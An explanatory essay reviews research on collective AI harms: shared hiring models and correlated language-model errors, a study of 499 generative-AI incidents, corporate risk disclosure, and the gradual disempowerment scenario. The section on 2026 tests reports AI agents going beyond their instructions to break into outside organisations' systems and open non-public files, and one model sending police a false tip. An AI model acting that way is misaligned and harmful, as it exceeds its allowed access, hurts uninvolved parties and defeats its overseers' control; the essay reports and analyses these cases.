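Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4%. A shared tool that is far more accurate than the recruiters still makes both firms better off, and under some other models of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can also improve results drastically if they account for rivals pursuing the same candidates.

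The danger to employers therefore looks modest. But these totals measure only the quality of the people hired, not how repeated rejection affects an applicant.

### How often language models make the same mistake

An employer who worries about monoculture could choose a different supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this would help. It uses the answers that 349 language models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on another. Good models often agree because they are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

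On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest.

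Kim and colleagues then had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms picked at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models thus removes most of the overlap, but many more applicants get no interview than if firms picked at random. Some of the résumés were a poor fit for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections.

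Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work also finds shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges of other systems' work. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated opinions, ten such judges are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones, which matches the paper's figure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that errors also overlap between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and that paying for a vendor's higher tier does not help.

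Biases can overlap in the same way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of résumés with different names. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model released since 2024 for which the paper has complete gender data either favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, or showed no gap. An employer who replaced one recent model with another might well get a bias in the same direction.

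### Repeated rejection in real hiring

Evidence from real hiring is rare because an employer sees only its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by using records from a vendor, pymetrics, which cover almost 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to pick out people who play like the employer's current staff. On average, pymetrics advises against 42% of applications, and a human recruiter is then unlikely to look at them. If a person applies for another job through pymetrics within 330 days, pymetrics reuses their game results.

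Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none, compared with roughly 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The study's own baseline, which accounts for differences in rejection rates between positions, is also well below the observed figures.

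The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few applicants were screened by the same one twice. Most of the overlap must therefore come from different models that score people on the same game results.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Those firms used a mixture of people and software, and their rejections overlapped no more than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the shared vendor is responsible, because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which gives employers a good reason to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

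The researchers also simulated how many applications people would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. They had pymetrics run about 940 people through 495 of its models, and each person was recommended by at least 52. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs like those they had really chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

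### Are separate judges any better?

Employers with the same model may still use different cut-offs. In the ten-employer example, suppose the strictest employer wrongly rejects 48% of qualified applicants, the most lenient 12%, and the average is still 30%. Only the 12% who fall below the lowest cut-off are then rejected everywhere. This share depends entirely on the most lenient employer. It is much lower than the 30% rejected everywhere when all ten use the same cut-off, but still far above the 6 in a million expected if their errors were independent.

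Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job however firms choose. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival hires the next person on its list. The 3 in 10 in the example are people no employer would shortlist at a fixed cut-off, but employers would lower the cut-off if posts stayed empty.

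This is right about the total, and some applicants even gain. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that under a shared ranking, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because the firms all want the same people. A shared ranking also helps people who can't apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one only about doubled a person's chance of finding a job when all firms used one model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random.

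It matters more whether the same people are rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan show that separate algorithms can also reject the same person year after year, and they think a decent algorithm would rank people differently as they gain experience and credentials. But somebody who did badly at the pymetrics games could not improve the result for most of a year. Long unemployment also makes later interviews less likely, so an early run of rejections can do lasting damage.

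Human recruiters share errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. A hundred recruiters would therefore not give a hundred independent opinions, and they might be less accurate than the model they replaced. But their prejudices vary from firm to firm. In an earlier analysis of the invented applications, which Bommasani and colleagues cited in 2022, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias, so a candidate who met prejudice at one firm had a better chance at many others.

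The strongest argument for a shared model is that its owner can correct an error for every employer at once, while a hundred recruiters would each need to change. Gao and colleagues found a shift between older and newer models, which suggests that such biases can change quickly, although a gap in the opposite direction does not fix the problem. Somebody also has to notice the error, and an employer who never meets the applicants its software rejects does not find out how well they would have worked. Hedden and Raghavan regard this failure to try unfamiliar candidates as perhaps the best argument against monoculture. In their simulations, users who always chose the option that looked best were more likely to miss the better one if they all had the same information.

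### Common exposures of employers and banks

Like the fifty banks that owned the same bonds, each of the ten employers passes its own test while the group has a problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a closer parallel from the financial crisis. They quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

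Employers that use the same screening model share an exposure, but without the contagion seen among banks. A bank that sells bonds lowers their price, which forces other banks to sell. One employer's rejection of an applicant doesn't change the next employer's decision, unless a long gap on the applicant's résumé counts against him. The harm grows as more applicants are rejected, but those rejections don't set off further ones, so a halt like the one in trading on 6 May 2010 would do little for those already rejected. An outage at a large vendor would be more like a financial shock, since it could delay hiring at thousands of employers on the same day.

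Employers also bear a smaller share of the harm they cause than the banks did. Banks that misjudged mortgages lost money on them, and some failed. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant usually hires another good one and may never learn of the mistake. The rejected applicant bears the loss, although it is usually smaller than a victim's loss in a severe recession.

None of the hundreds of employers determines the outcome alone, and none can see what the others' software recommends. But the vendor chose the games, trained the models, and holds the results of people who applied to several of its clients. It could have calculated the rate of repeated rejection at any time, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the vendor than for an employer.

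### What a regulator would have to collect

Existing rules mostly look at one employer or one model at a time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, class monoculture among the effects of wide use that nobody can predict from the model alone. US employers with at least 100 staff already report the make-up of their workforce every year, but those reports are anonymous totals, and nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one firm to the next. To see the overlap, a regulator would need a record of each screening decision with at least:

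- a code for the applicant that is the same at every employer, with the name removed
- the employer, the position and the date
- the score, the cut-off and the employer's final decision
- the vendor, the version of the model and any other company's model underneath it

The records would have to keep positions separate. US regulators generally look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Across all pymetrics jobs combined, Black applicants' selection rate was 90% of white applicants', which passes this test, but about 11% of the individual positions failed it for Black applicants. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let auditors pool data from many employers, which would hide these failures.

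Vendors are the easiest source of data, because each already holds records from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain these records, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access. Otherwise, researchers depend on companies to volunteer their data, and the pymetrics findings may discourage vendors from doing so.

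A regulator with complete records from one vendor still could not see which errors its models share with a competitor's. To find these, the regulator could send the same test applications through every vendor's software, much as Kim and colleagues did with résumés. This needs no personal data, and the regulator would know which test applicants were qualified. Vendors that score people on games or video interviews would be harder to include, because real people would have to take each company's test.

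## Who was harmed in 499 generative AI incidents

The pymetrics records covered every screening decision, whether or not anybody complained. Researchers lack comparable records for most other uses of AI, so they usually turn to incident databases, public collections of cases that somebody reported, often a journalist. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 cases involving generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, audio or video. In most of them, the people harmed had not used the system.

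### How the researchers coded the incidents

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined two databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Anyone can submit cases to both, and editors review them. The researchers went through the cases by hand and kept those in which generative AI was at fault. They left out a third collection, run by the OECD, because software compiles it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

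Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. For every case they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed groups, up to two kinds of harm, and every contributing failure.

Victims fell into seven groups. Three had dealt with the system directly and on purpose: individual users, people using it for an organisation, and its developers or deployers. The other four had not: individuals, such as the subject of a fake video; organisations, such as a magazine that receives AI-written stories; communities, such as visual artists; and society at large.

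The researchers had to guess in some cases. One chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they could not know whether this was a mistake, so they assumed it was. When a case involved more than two kinds of harm, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by how many people were harmed. That rule favours harm to society over harm to a single user, so it may slightly exaggerate the share of outsiders. It only affects those cases, though, and is unlikely to have reversed the result.

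### Harm to people who had not used the system

The most common category was harm to people's autonomy, which includes many cases of impersonation. In all but one of these cases, the victims were individuals or organisations that had not used the system. Political and economic harms fell on society in all but one case. Only damage to reputation tended to fall on the system's users.

Li and colleagues also recorded what had gone wrong:

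| Where the failure arose | Number | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56), failure to do what users expect (36), vulnerability to hostile prompts (19) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86), poor training data (25) |
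| Release | 9 | A use the developer had not anticipated (6), lack of openness about what the model can do (3) |

The numbers add up to more than 499 because several failures can contribute to one incident. For example, ChatGPT invented court cases, and a Canadian lawyer cited them without checking them.

About 60% of the incidents involved a problem in how people used the system, and about 40% involved somebody who meant to do harm. Malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text. It included fraud by people impersonating company executives, fake pornography of real people and false videos of politicians. The most common harm to users came from false statements presented as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's abilities mostly protects its users, while outsiders depend more on controls over how people use it.

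Such controls are hard to apply once anyone can download and alter a model. When the researchers could identify the tool used to make fake pornography, it was built on a freely available model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect the same is true of most of the worst applications, but public reports often don't name the model.

People who choose to use a risky technology normally accept some of the risk, which gives them a reason to be careful. A fraudster who clones an executive's voice risks prison but faces no danger from the cloned voice. Li and colleagues add that the victims rarely share in the benefits of generative AI, but their data cover only harm and so cannot show this. For example, an accountant deceived by a cloned voice may well use a chatbot at work every day.

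### An earlier study with the opposite result

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and that most were not malicious. Both studies found that harm to autonomy was the most common kind.

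Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. An older system, such as a car's driver assistance, typically does harm by failing while somebody is relying on it. Generative AI can do harm by working well, because people can use a convincing fake to deceive others. A smaller study by Hutiri and colleagues, covering 35 incidents with speech generators, supports this explanation. It also found that most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used the generator.

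The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues read each one themselves. Who counts as a user is also not always obvious. A job applicant who plays pymetrics games deals directly with the software, but only because an employer requires it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, put such people in a separate category of "participants". If one study counts the applicant as a user and another as an outsider, their findings about who was harmed will differ even when the facts are the same. Researchers would have to apply one set of definitions to both kinds of AI to find out how much of the difference is real.

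The pattern for generative AI may also change. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that delusions encouraged by chatbots and scams using deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) have both been rising steadily. The delusions harm users first, whereas the scams mostly harm outsiders.

### Why a deepfake fraud is not an unstructured collective harm

Suppose a fraudster imitates a chief executive's voice and persuades an employee to transfer $200,000. The fraudster gains and the company loses, so the originator-victim asymmetry is very clear. But one person planned the fraud, and it would not have happened without him. The telephone company and the developer of the voice software also contributed, but the fraudster stands out as the person who did it, like the bomber in Kahn's lecture hall.

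The 499 incidents are therefore good evidence of asymmetry but weak evidence of unstructured collective harm, because in at least the 198 cases of malicious use, someone intended the damage, even if nobody could find that person. The developer of the AI tool may share the blame, particularly if it built the tool to make fake nude pictures, and whether it should pay is a question for liability law.

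Some of the other cases are closer to pollution from traffic. Several magazines closed their online submission pages because so many people were sending them poor AI-written stories. Li and colleagues found no name for this in earlier lists of harms, and called it "overburdening ecosystems". Imagine that 500 people each send a magazine one such story, and that an editor needs five minutes to reject it:

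500 × 5 minutes = 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours

The magazine loses a week of an editor's time, although no contributor took up more than five minutes of it. The contributors have no plan and don't know one another. Genuine writers bear much of the harm because they then have nowhere to send their work.

Problems with data collection fall between these two cases. A developer that copies millions of pictures from the internet without asking has made a structured decision, as the chemical company's directors did. Each artist may lose very little, but the artists know whom to sue, and some creators have sued. They still lack a cheap way to recover small individual losses.

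A harm with one culprit can still spread through a system. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in US share prices. The harm reached shareholders through the reactions of other traders, and much of the damage in the flash crash spread the same way.

### Harm that accumulates without an incident

The magazines appear in the data because they closed their submission pages. If they had stayed open and their editors had worked late instead, there might have been nothing to report. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC requires it to be sudden, so Li and colleagues warn that harm which builds up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, is unlikely to appear. They deliberately did not speculate about such harm when coding the incidents.

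Some harms that build up slowly, including psychological dependence on chatbots and isolation from other people, would fall mainly on users. If these harms turned out to be widespread, users would bear a larger share of the total harm than they did in the 499 incidents.

Reports are also a poor guide to how common even sudden harm is. Journalists like to cover deepfakes of famous people, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own tests, and employees may hide that they use AI. Booth cites AI Incident Database figures showing that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025. AI may be doing more harm, but people are also using it more and reporters are paying more attention. These causes cannot be separated using the databases, which do not count the uses of AI in which nothing went wrong.

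To detect gradual harm, researchers would have to measure the same thing repeatedly, ideally starting before people adopt the technology. For the magazines, they could record the number of submissions each month, the share that AI wrote and the hours editors spent on all of them. For critical thinking, they could test the same few thousand students every year and compare heavy chatbot users with the rest. They would also need usage records from developers, since students' own estimates may be unreliable. Even then, heavy users may differ from other students in ways that would have affected their scores anyway. The World Bank's estimates of poverty after the 2008 crisis had a similar weakness.

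The databases could improve somewhat without such studies. The AI Incident Database already has a category for "variants", which are new incidents that involve the same system as an earlier one and have similar causes and harm. Counting variants would show when a minor fault was affecting thousands of people, but only if somebody reported each case. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is developing a confidential database, which may lead companies to report faults they would otherwise conceal. The database would still be of little use for harm that nobody experiences as an event.

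### Companies' silence about harm to the public

Investors might be expected to press companies to prevent harm that could cost them money. US rules already require publicly traded companies to warn investors about risks that could matter to them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these warnings cover the harm that AI does. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the OECD's, and could compare 1,901 of them with filings that a company involved had made before and after the incident. They used language models to classify the incidents and the warnings, and checked samples by hand.

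For half of the 1,901 incidents, no company involved disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In one of these cases, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

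Disclosure has improved for AI risks in general. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share has stayed at 96% since the start of 2024.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is that harm to the public at large rarely gives anyone a claim against the company. A person whose data a company misuses can complain, sue or leave, all of which cost the company money. Someone whose country has worse news coverage generally can't do any of these things. If this is right, the managers of a well-run company could read every warning in its accounts and still miss the harm it does to society.

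The study does not prove this, because it measures what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Some companies may have faced a financial risk without disclosing it. For a company as large as Alphabet, Google's owner, almost any single incident may be too small to matter to investors. Most of the 9,001 incidents also involved no company that files these reports. OpenAI was not in the sample, although it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

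Fraud harms identifiable people, yet companies gave no warning of that type of risk in 42% of the matched fraud cases. When criminals advertise a scam on Facebook with a deepfake, the victims lose their savings, and US law largely protects the platform from liability for what others post. A harm can therefore cost the company whose system carried it very little, even when the culprit and victims are clear.

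Companies also rarely respond in public. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of their 962 cases included a formal response from a developer, a deployer or another party. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, finds that developers and users report too few of them.

Richards and colleagues did not find more accountability where the responsible company was publicly known. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew little or no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes whose makers were unknown. Organisations that suffered harm seemed to get fuller responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post, though the evidence for this is tentative.

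### Break-ins during AI tests in 2026

From July 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and one of Meta's had broken into another company. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* lists these cases and others, including one in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

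The developers created the risk and stood to gain from the tests, while the organisations that bore it had no part in them. The deepfake frauds had the same asymmetry, but here the developers are large, well-known companies that admitted what had happened. The harm was also not diffuse, because each break-in came from a particular company's test. Connecting that company to the damage therefore doesn't require Kagan's probabilities or Nefsky's account of helping, and Hugging Face could sue OpenAI in the ordinary way.

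Ignorance is a weak excuse for these developers. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened in April, but the company discovered them only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Like the hiring vendor, it already had the records it needed to find the problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken the first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. The subpoenas are more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI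 safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives.

The inquiry may not lead to penalties. The FTC confirmed it without saying whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its main power is to act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, which fits the break-ins imperfectly because the direct victims were organisations. The agency might find it easier to pursue a company for telling customers that its safeguards were reliable.

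FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that an AI agent is an independent actor that breaks loose. He argues that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" The comparison is not exact, since the agents went beyond their instructions. His other suggestion avoids this problem by making a developer that instructs agents in a security test liable for the harm if the test ends in a real hack. The developer chose to run a dangerous test and is better placed than any outsider to contain it.

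Other authorities are acting on different harms. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law over the safety and mental health of young people who use ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The alleged victims in that case are users, not outsiders. Engadget also reports new incidents that month, including one in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI had delayed its newest model over safety concerns.

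Meta blamed its own case on Irregular, an outside company that ran the test and had set it up wrongly. A court may have to decide how much responsibility Meta can pass on, since Meta supplied the model and chose the tester. Irregular has also tested models for Anthropic, which makes it a common exposure. If several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake in its test setup can put outsiders at risk from all of their models. To find such links, a regulator would have to ask all the developers which outside companies run their tests.

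## Gradual disempowerment: a scenario of catastrophe through ordinary adoption

Incident databases are poorly suited to harm that builds up over decades. The largest harm of this kind that researchers have described is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government because organisations replace them with AI, one job and one decision at a time. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that most later work discusses. The argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and its support comes mostly from history and reasoning about incentives.

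### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite data available in 2024 showing that payments for labour made up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A café's customers, for example, can buy coffee because other employers pay them to work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives governments a reason to educate citizens and limits how badly they can treat them. Even a dictator depends on guards who could refuse an order.

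Each organisation may nonetheless gain by replacing people. A company can copy an AI system cheaply, run it all night and pay no social security contributions for it. A firm that has staff check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Expectations can speed up the replacement. If students believe AI will soon do all translation, they have little reason to train as translators, and employers will later find fewer people who can do the job.

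Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave no such work. The rest of their argument depends on this, because institutions will still need people if people keep an advantage in a large part of the economy.

People lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. A strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers the same day. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, already have less reason to listen to their citizens. In culture, beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical set of notes, calls this "a great point".

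Changes in the economy, culture and the state also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the weaker rules they obtain make them richer. People cannot simply use one system to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, so it gains power over them just as it needs them less.

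Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the law requires. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in human extinction. Absolute disempowerment is harder to reach because a prosperous population would have to lose its wealth and legal protection as well as its influence.

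### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most writing about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects, has focused on an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

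Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms weaken society until even a modest shock, which a healthier society would have survived, can cause a catastrophe. She compares their build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The 2008 financial crisis followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, when falling house prices hit banks that years of borrowing had already weakened.

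Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, gradual disempowerment may never include a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and from the breakdown of civilisation. On its definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. Elections could continue throughout. The definition means that nobody could be sure the loss was permanent while there was still a chance to reverse it.

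### Originators who become victims

Gradual disempowerment is the purest AI case of unstructured collective harm by deployers. Thousands of firms and agencies adopt AI without a common plan, and hardly any of them could prevent the outcome by refusing. It also meets Kahn's condition that the result be worse than the sum of the separate wrongs, because replacing a clerk with software is often not wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local and often rational delegations. Humanity has no central authority that could decide how much to delegate.

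Some contributions are larger and more deliberate. A parliament's vote to automate the army could be decisive for its country. The few frontier developers can also shape the process by campaigning against regulation, which Kulveit and colleagues say AI companies have an incentive to do. These actors can't easily object that their own contribution makes no difference.

Originator-victim asymmetry takes an unusual form here, which an invented example can show. Suppose 1,000 firms can each save $10 million a year by automating, and that each firm's decision costs society $50 million a year in lost influence, if anyone could put a price on it. To keep the example simple, the owners of the 1,000 firms are the whole society and share the cost equally. One firm's decision then costs its own owners

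$50 million / 1,000 = $50,000

so automating looks like an excellent bargain. Once every firm has done it, each firm's owners have gained $10 million and lost

1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million

They are all $40 million worse off. This is the tragedy of the commons that Linarelli describes, in which the people who cause the harm are the same people who suffer it.

A credit boom comes close to this, since lenders can ruin themselves too, as many did in 2008. But a lender who saw the danger could stop lending, accept lower profits for a few years and buy cheaply after the crash. A firm that refuses to use AI may have no crash to wait for. Its rivals stay ahead, so it gains little from having seen the danger.

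The asymmetry also returns when gains and losses fall at different times or in different places. A manager who automates a company at 55 may enjoy the profits for the rest of her life, while the loss of influence falls on people who are now children. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Since Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, many people could lose influence after gaining little from the technology, which would put them in much the same position as Svetlova's Spanish farmer.

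Some critics doubt that everyone would lose, because they expect shareholders, company directors or governments to notice the drift and keep their own power. If they are right, a small group would gain at everyone else's expense, and the asymmetry would be at least as strong as in finance. The outcome would also be less accidental, because that group would have a reason to defend it.

Contributors can know of the danger in general, at least since the argument appeared in January 2025, but their knowledge is weaker than a driver's knowledge that exhaust fumes damage health, because nobody has yet observed a society that no longer needs its people. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may expose society to serious harm.

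The harm spreads mainly through competition and through the links between the economy, culture and the state. Unlike the swaps that tied AIG to its buyers, these links do not appear in anyone's accounts. Institutions may also have a common exposure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has been resilient because its many parts fail in different ways. If most ministries, newspapers and banks take advice from a few similar models, they are more likely to make the same mistake, as employers that share a screening model do.

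### Votes, property and honest advice

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes and property would keep people influential, though they accept that people could stay rich for some time by owning shares in AI companies, living on the dividends and electing governments that tax the rest. They cite an essay by Millidge, who notes that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example supports only part of the claim, since the landowners lost power to other people and many remained wealthy.

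Norway is a better test of whether democracy can survive when the state has little need for its citizens. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway as a counterexample to the poor democratic record of mineral-rich countries, because it invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can last if they are in place before the oil money arrives. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so the country doesn't show what would happen if the state needed neither their labour nor their money.

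Another objection is that AI systems aligned with their users' interests could warn them, for example by telling a minister that automating one more department would leave nobody able to check the results. Such warnings would inform people but would not remove the incentive to automate. In the 1,000-firm example, an honest AI adviser would have to tell each firm that it gains by automating, whatever the others do. It could also tell all of them that they need a common rule, and might help them negotiate one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose better forecasting tools and AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf. The objection is therefore stronger if people use AI to make agreements with one another than if each uses it only to get ahead.

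*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses mathematically how an AI with its own objective may erode a person's power even if it can only answer questions. Restricting AI to giving advice is therefore not enough to keep people in charge, although this doesn't refute the case for a truly loyal adviser.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes things worse and treats the public as passive. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

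This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of power would disappear, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. Resistance would therefore have to succeed fairly early.

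### Measuring lost influence

The scenario is hard to test while it is unfolding. Rising wages would not count against it, because Kulveit and colleagues describe one possible path in which wages grow for years and collapse only shortly before full automation. A fall in labour's share of income would not clearly support it either. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that this share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examines. If so, a technology that reduced the share would raise wages, at least for a time.

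A useful indicator has to separate influence from prosperity. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares several mathematical measures of power on this basis. One of them, called POWER, averages the best results a person could achieve over many possible goals. It gives a high score to someone who receives good things whatever she does, such as a citizen living on a generous state income she cannot change. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, but not whether she can get what she wants.

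Kulveit and colleagues propose more practical indicators but give values for almost none of them. The only large-scale measurements come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

| Indicator | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US GDP paid to labour | Kulveit and colleagues | About 60% |
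| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Kulveit and colleagues | None given |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Kulveit and colleagues | None given |
| Amount AI systems spend without supervision | Kulveit and colleagues | None given |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Kulveit and colleagues | None given |
| Complexity of legislation | Kulveit and colleagues | None given |
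| Conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% |
| Conversations with signs that a user's view of reality was distorted | Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% |
| Conversations with signs that a user acted against their own values | Sharma and colleagues | 0.018% |

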